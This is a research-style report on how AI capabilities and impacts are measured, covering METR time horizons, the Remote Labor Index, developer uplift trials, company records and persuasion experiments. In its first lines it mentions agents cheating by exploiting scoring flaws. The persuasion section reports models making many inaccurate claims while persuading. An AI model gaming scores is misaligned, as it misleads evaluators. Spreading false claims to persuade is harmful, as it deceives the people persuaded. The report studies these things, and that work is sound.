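METR then runs the AI agent on every task, six times each. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 analysis of its own statistics, METR gives a formula equivalent to

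probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the slope.

Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.85. The formula predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks, 64% of eight-hour tasks and 31% of 40-hour tasks. For the 80% horizon, the probability has to be 0.8, so (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, and

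t = 16 × (1/4)^(1/0.85) ≈ 3.1 hours.

Someone who needs the work to succeed four times out of five should therefore treat this as a three-hour model. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only 1.6 hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon in the first example is about four minutes, but METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

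A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

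### Running out of long tasks

METR's original results showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. Because so few long tasks remained unsolved, there is little evidence of where the model's limit lies.

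METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could conclude only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model that could solve half of all tasks that long would solve at least four of these five about 19% of the time by chance. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days on the enlarged task set. At that rate, going from 8.5 to 55 hours would take nearly a year.

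In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The tasks also changed between the two measurements, so better models account for only part of the rise from 16 hours to a week.

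The new set also includes a few tasks that a computer cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time for them.

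### Firm trend, soft numbers

Small choices in the analysis can move a horizon by hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

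A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

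The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR's overestimates are probably largest for the tasks that look longest, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

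Another correction works in the opposite direction, because METR's averages leave out people who gave up or failed, many of whom would have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that makes every task seem twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones, such as one caused by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, could change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

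The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

Time horizons can double steadily even if some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose. A jump from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Forecasters who extend the trend to month-long tasks are assuming that the relationship does not bend similarly, in either direction, beyond METR's longest tasks.

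### The price of timing people

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set. Cost is one reason. At $119 an hour, the rate for TasteVal's experts, an attempt at a one-hour task costs $119 and an attempt at a 40-hour task costs $4,760. These are the costs of timing three successful attempts at each of 50 tasks:

| Length of task | Expert hours | Cost if everyone succeeds | Cost if half fail |
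|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | $17,850 | $35,700 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $714,000 | $1.43 million |
| 160 hours | 24,000 | $2.86 million | $5.71 million |

The last column assumes that people who fail work as long as those who succeed. Even if everyone succeeded, the 160-hour tasks would take one person about 12 years of work, or a team of 12 about a year. Few experts would spend a month on a task whose result nobody will use, and those who would may not be typical.

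Paying for fewer human attempts at a task makes the estimate of its length less certain. METR estimates that a single attempt has an 80% chance of falling within a factor of about 2.7 of the true length, and that the mean of three attempts has the same chance of falling within a factor of 1.8. A task that METR lists as 40 hours long after one attempt could easily be a 20-hour task that the person found difficult.

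Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a fault. If each hour of work had a 1% chance of involving an ambiguous instruction or a wrong test, 1% of one-hour tasks would be faulty, compared with 33% of 40-hour tasks. The 1% is illustrative, but faults are common in practice. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. Finding such a fault in a 40-hour task may take a reviewer days.

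Long tasks also become less like real work when designers make them self-contained. A programmer can reasonably spend an hour alone on a clear assignment, but over a month would normally ask questions, rely on colleagues and learn that the client wants something else. Leaving these out makes the project measurable but removes much of what makes it difficult.

### Weeks of work that score themselves

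MirrorCode, in which an AI rebuilds an existing program, avoids some of these costs. The original program serves as the answer key, so the designers can add a longer task by choosing a larger program.

In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours, based on its own set of tasks. The two results are compatible because a model can do much better on one kind of task than on another that would take a human just as long. Rebuilding a program suits AI especially well because the model never has to guess what a client wants and can work through the program's functions one at a time.

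MirrorCode solves the scoring problem but not the timing problem, because "weeks" is Epoch AI's judgment, not the measured time of a person who did the job. Contamination is also a risk, since a model may have seen a public program's source code during training. METR helped build MirrorCode hoping to get longer tasks, but its tasks were less typical of software work than METR's existing ones, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished. MirrorCode provides good evidence that models can keep a large, precisely defined piece of work on track, which many people doubted in 2025, but little evidence about work whose goal is open to interpretation.

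### Code that passes its tests but cannot be used

Automatic scoring can also pass AI work that nobody would accept. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) checked this on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. METR had already used the tasks in a trial of how AI affects experienced developers' speed. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours.

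One task asked for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting any visible character. This is difficult because a computer may store a single emoji as several codes. The function's original developer had also written 26 tests for it. METR gave the task to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without showing it the tests, then ran them on the agent's code.

Across the 18 tasks, the agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. That is close to the 44% that the time-horizon formula gives for a 1.3-hour task, using a slope of 0.85 and METR's earlier estimate of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

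METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, asking whether the project could adopt the code without substantial extra work. None was good enough, including the four that passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and two had other problems, such as code that would be hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers took per task.

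Four attempts is a small sample. If half of all passing code were usable, four attempts in a row would all be unusable about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' own developers, both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent used a basic scaffold. But later evidence suggests that the gap persisted after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human developers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

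Code that passes the tests but needs 26 minutes of repair still saves time if the person would otherwise have needed more than an hour. The tests are misleading only if a pass is taken to mean that the work is finished. On a project lasting weeks, however, later code builds on earlier code, so missing tests and confusing structure may create far more work than they did on these short tasks.

### Would a client pay for it?

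The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses human evaluators to judge AI agents' work on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, graphic design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the client supplied and the work that a paid professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and the evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

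In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a stone of a different cut, and needs a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. In another, the agent must make a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, given only a recorded voiceover. No program could decide whether either result is good enough.

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the rates that newer models had reached by mid-2026:

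| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's rate has a margin of error of nearly five points, so its lead over the early agents is far too large to be luck. The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so 15.8% probably understates what AI could do by the end of 2026.

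Part of the rise came from stronger scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety used for the last three entries. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The agent could spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. This setup is the right way to test what AI can do for a client, but testing an older model in it would help show how fast the models themselves are improving.

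The automation rate also does not capture progress on work that evaluators still reject. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless and a client would not have accepted it. A model could improve on every project without changing its automation rate, and the rate could then rise quickly once much of its work became acceptable. A sudden jump in the rate is therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

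### When an AI does the judging

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, in line with the 3.3% that people had accepted. On newer models, the judge's automation rates were more than double those from human evaluators: 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

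Even if the judge accepted all of GPT-5.5's good work, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the work that people rejected. For Opus 4.8 the minimum is 11%. For the earlier agents, the figure can't have been more than about 3%. The judge had been accurate on the earlier agents but was badly wrong about the newer models, evidently because their failures were much harder to recognise.

In one bathroom design project, for example, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic images made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model unrelated to the picture. To notice the problem, an evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software, which today's AI agents are still poor at using. An AI judge therefore shares a weakness with the agents it is judging, as in the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice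 questions.

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so developers could use it to choose between two versions of an agent. But when only a few percent of the work is acceptable, a small rate of false acceptance can exceed the true automation rate. A forecaster who relied on the judge would think AI could do almost three times as much freelance work as it can.

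### Human time against human acceptance

The RLI records how long each professional took, so the Center for AI Safety could check whether time horizons work for freelance projects. It found that they do not. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so there is no project length at which agents start to fail. Agents failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, and took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. Human time is a useful measure of difficulty within software, where METR developed it, but a one-week horizon in software is almost no evidence of whether an AI can edit a one-minute advertisement.

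The two methods need human work at different stages. METR spends heavily on measuring human times at the start, and can then test a new model in one or two weeks with about a thousand automatically scored runs. That spending would be worthwhile if the tasks stayed useful for years, but METR's enlarged set was nearly saturated within a month of its release. The RLI gets its human work from projects that clients had already paid for, and scores can still rise far above 15.8%. But it needs new human judgments for every model. If an evaluator spent an hour on each project, judging one model would take six working weeks, and running an agent with Fable 5's budget would cost as much as $36,000.

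Automatic tests give the same verdict every time, unlike people. That consistency seems to be of limited value here, because the tests in METR's study did not check documentation or quality, which the projects' developers cared about. Human evaluators can notice such problems without anyone listing them beforehand. They can also be fooled, and that will become more likely as AI work gets more polished. OpenAI's GDPval, another test built on professional work, offers some reassurance about human consistency, because its experts agreed with one another about five percentage points more often than its automatic grader agreed with them.

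The RLI is also the more realistic of the two, since somebody once paid for every project in it. METR warns that its horizons describe what a newly hired person or an outside contractor could do, because the people it times have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the code would often be much faster. Freelance work has some of the same limitation, because a client can hand it to a stranger with a written brief, whereas most work inside a company can't be handed over that way.

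Records from inside AI companies suggest this limitation matters a great deal. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which uses models' scores on a general capability index instead of direct measurements by METR. But a factor of 33 is far larger than any statistical correction to METR's horizons, so most of the gap probably reflects a real difference between well-specified tasks and everyday work.

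## Field trials and workplace records

Researchers can study how AI affects everyday work by giving it to people who already do that work and measuring the change in what they achieve, which is called uplift. In an uplift trial, researchers flip a coin for each task to decide whether the person may use AI, then compare how long the two sets of tasks take or how good the results are. Without the coin flip, people would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and those tasks may be easier to begin with. The trial needs no answer key because the people doing the work decide when it is finished.

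### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

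Setting the list of tasks beforehand avoids a problem in other field trials, which count lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. Another solution is to give everyone the same artificial task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server, and Becker and colleagues report a 56% speedup from AI. But they note that models have probably seen many similar programs in training.

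METR's measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

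Developers were free to ignore AI on any task, so they probably kept using it because they thought it was helping. Some also found it less tiring, which may have made up for a little lost time. In screen recordings, they wrote less code themselves and spent more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they complained that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects.

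Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to newer projects, unfamiliar code or better models. Uplift also differs from what an agent can do alone, which METR measured in its separate code study of 18 of these tasks.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
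|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest a speedup, but METR (2026) concluded in February that they were not reliable evidence of its size. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

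Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on 50 of them and doesn't affect the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial contains 60 tasks, and AI helps with only ten of them. All 60 would take 60 hours without AI and 55 with it, so the measured saving is about 8%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

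The bias can even reverse a trend, making a better model look worse. If a better model cuts the time on those 50 tasks by 80%, the true saving rises to 40%. But developers may then be less willing to do those tasks without AI. If they withhold 48 of the 50, the measured saving falls to about 3%. METR thinks withholding affected only a minority of its developers and tasks, so the bias in its trial was probably smaller than in these examples.

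Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the slow tasks, the no-AI tasks left in the comparison are the quick ones, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

Running several agents at once causes a different problem. A developer who uses two agents to finish two one-hour tasks in the same hour may record an hour for each. The trial would then show no saving, although the developer did two hours' work in one.

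METR is considering several other designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But AI enthusiasts could still refuse to join, and the trial would need more people because developers differ in speed. Giving everyone the same tasks would mean using artificial ones again, as in the web server trial. Short, well-paid trials might persuade more people to comply, but they would not suit long projects.

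### OpenAI's records of its own research

A company can study the tasks its staff already give to agents, which avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes sorting these tasks by how long a person would probably need and using an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

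OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure the agents' improvement alone. For example, if monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of a workload and the rest was work on serving code, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents did not improve. The figures could also understate the agents' progress, because OpenAI's researchers have begun to delegate more complex work and the tasks within each time band may have become harder.

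The September figures left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures did the same and a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, the true success rate behind the 46% could be from 37% to 57%. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention.

Other company statistics are easier to collect but measure results less directly. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure includes unproductive time, so an agent stuck on a bug for eight hours still adds a full workday to the agents' total.

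OpenAI has an interest in these numbers because it sells coding agents. It had also publicly set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, and it announced that it had succeeded based on its own measurements. But sales are not its only concern, since its chief scientist used the same weekend to warn about the dangers of faster progress and call for a slowdown (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Publishing a 25% success rate on an important kind of engineering is also some evidence of candour. Outsiders can't examine the tasks or check whether the classifier was right, but an independent reviewer could do both with access to a few hundred randomly chosen sessions.

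### Asking scientists and engineers

Surveys can cover work that leaves no record with an AI company. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Most of the study's authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

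Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. Saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

The larger uncertainty is whether people know how much time they save. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged this by about 40 percentage points. An error half that size would erase a reported saving of seven hours in a 40-hour week. Scientists using much better tools in 2026 probably save time, but the survey can't establish how much.

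People may also save time on work that matters little. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Repeating that week's work without AI would take 3.9 weeks, yet the website may add almost nothing to the research.

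METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the earlier trial had misjudged theirs. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. For future surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become.

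Researchers can also ask people what they would give up to keep AI. The median respondent in METR's survey would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary, and the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff. Respondents didn't have to make these sacrifices, so their answers are clearer evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

### Estimating saved time from transcripts

Researchers can study transcripts of work with AI agents without relying on anyone's memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

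METR treats these ratios as a rough upper limit on uplift. In most of the 34 cases it checked, GPT-5 estimated a longer time than people did for the same work. METR counted human time in ten-minute blocks that contained at least one typed message, so half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing might not count. Some of the work would not have been done without AI, and in a sample of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. The ratio also leaves out the rest of the day. Someone who codes for four hours with a ratio of 4 and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall ratio of 2.5.

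Epoch AI used a similar method on public records, which outsiders can check. It studied 41 core contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, they produced work that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours. A year later, the share was 8%. The estimates came from three AI models, and for a typical code change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Because the same models judged both years, the increase is more reliable than either year's figure. But some of the increase could come from wordier code that looks like more work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, yet took longer to finish.

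### Whether delegated tasks are typical

People mostly give AI the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study found scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they considered hardest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

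A success rate on delegated tasks covers only the work that people chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 30 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed about 14 of the 100. Agents might also be able to do some of the other 70, but the records can't show this because the researchers didn't delegate those tasks.

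The tasks that people still do themselves probably include much of the research judgment that forecasters want to measure. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output in August 2026. This is weak evidence on its own, because a decision about what to study may take one paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The agents' success rates are therefore little evidence of how well agents would make those decisions.

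A company could learn more by randomly choosing tasks from everything its researchers plan to do and having an agent attempt them first. The sample would include tasks that people would normally keep for themselves. A failed attempt would use some computing power and checking time. A researcher could then do the task as usual, so nobody would have to work without AI.

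## Measuring persuasion when field experiments are restricted

METR could run its trials because the developers agreed to take part and knew what METR was measuring. A fully realistic trial of persuasion would have to be secret, which ethical rules rarely allow, so researchers usually pay volunteers to talk with an AI in an online survey. These surveys are now large enough to measure quite precisely how one conversation changes a volunteer's opinion. Using them to estimate how an AI campaign would affect a whole population is much harder.

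### From two ratings to an effect

In the standard experiment, a volunteer rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with an AI that tries to persuade them or, in the control group, one that discusses a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards they rate the statement again, and some researchers ask for a third rating weeks or months later.

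Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the control group ends at 51 and the other group at 61. The effect is 61 − 51, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's average removes changes that would have happened anyway, perhaps because people think harder about a question the second time. If the averages a month later are 50 and 54, the effect is 4 points, so 40% of it has lasted.

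An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead report the change in the percentage of people who support the statement, which is not comparable with the average change in points.

Comparing how persuasive two models are takes many people. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, a study needs about 1,570 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

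### What a conversation changes

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many people had assumed that evidence could not change such beliefs.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether AI persuades better when given personal information about its audience. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates against GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the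 opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between people without it. Salvi and colleagues also express this result as a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent, leaving out ties (1.812/(1 + 1.812)). Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

The interval around the 81.2% runs from 26% to 161%, and larger studies have found much less benefit from personal information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues, and found that personalization added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Salvi's participants had to argue an assigned side, which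 may explain some of the difference, but the evidence now suggests that personal data matters less than many people feared.

The number of factual claims mattered more. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of several persuasion strategies. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

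The same instruction made some models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make more mistakes when they produce many claims. Even so, a test that rewards only persuasion would favour the less accurate system.

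Conversations can also affect how people say they will vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, the effects reached about 10 points, and roughly one person in ten changed their stated vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to Giglietto's notes on the paper. The smaller American effect is unsurprising, since most voters already had firm opinions of both candidates.

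### AI against practised persuaders

None of this shows whether AI is better than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000. The experiments on political opinions gave these results:

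| Persuader | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |
| AI | about 13 | |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, nobody's estimated effect was higher than the AI average once the team allowed for chance.

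Speed explains most of the AI's lead. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The experiment also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner could do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI persuades better by text in the same amount of time, but not that it chooses better arguments.

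In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with campaign advertisements and with one another, using 19,145 participants. Conversations with models raised the share of people supporting an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude models ranked highest overall and Grok 4 lowest, but the order depended on the instructions. When simply asked to persuade, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17.4. When told to use information, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose to 20.3 and GPT-5's fell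 to 11.0. A ranking based on one prompt could easily put the wrong model first, and a low score may mean only that the testers did not find a prompt that suits the model.

### Opinions and actions

Volunteers can change a rating without committing to anything, so some researchers measure what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

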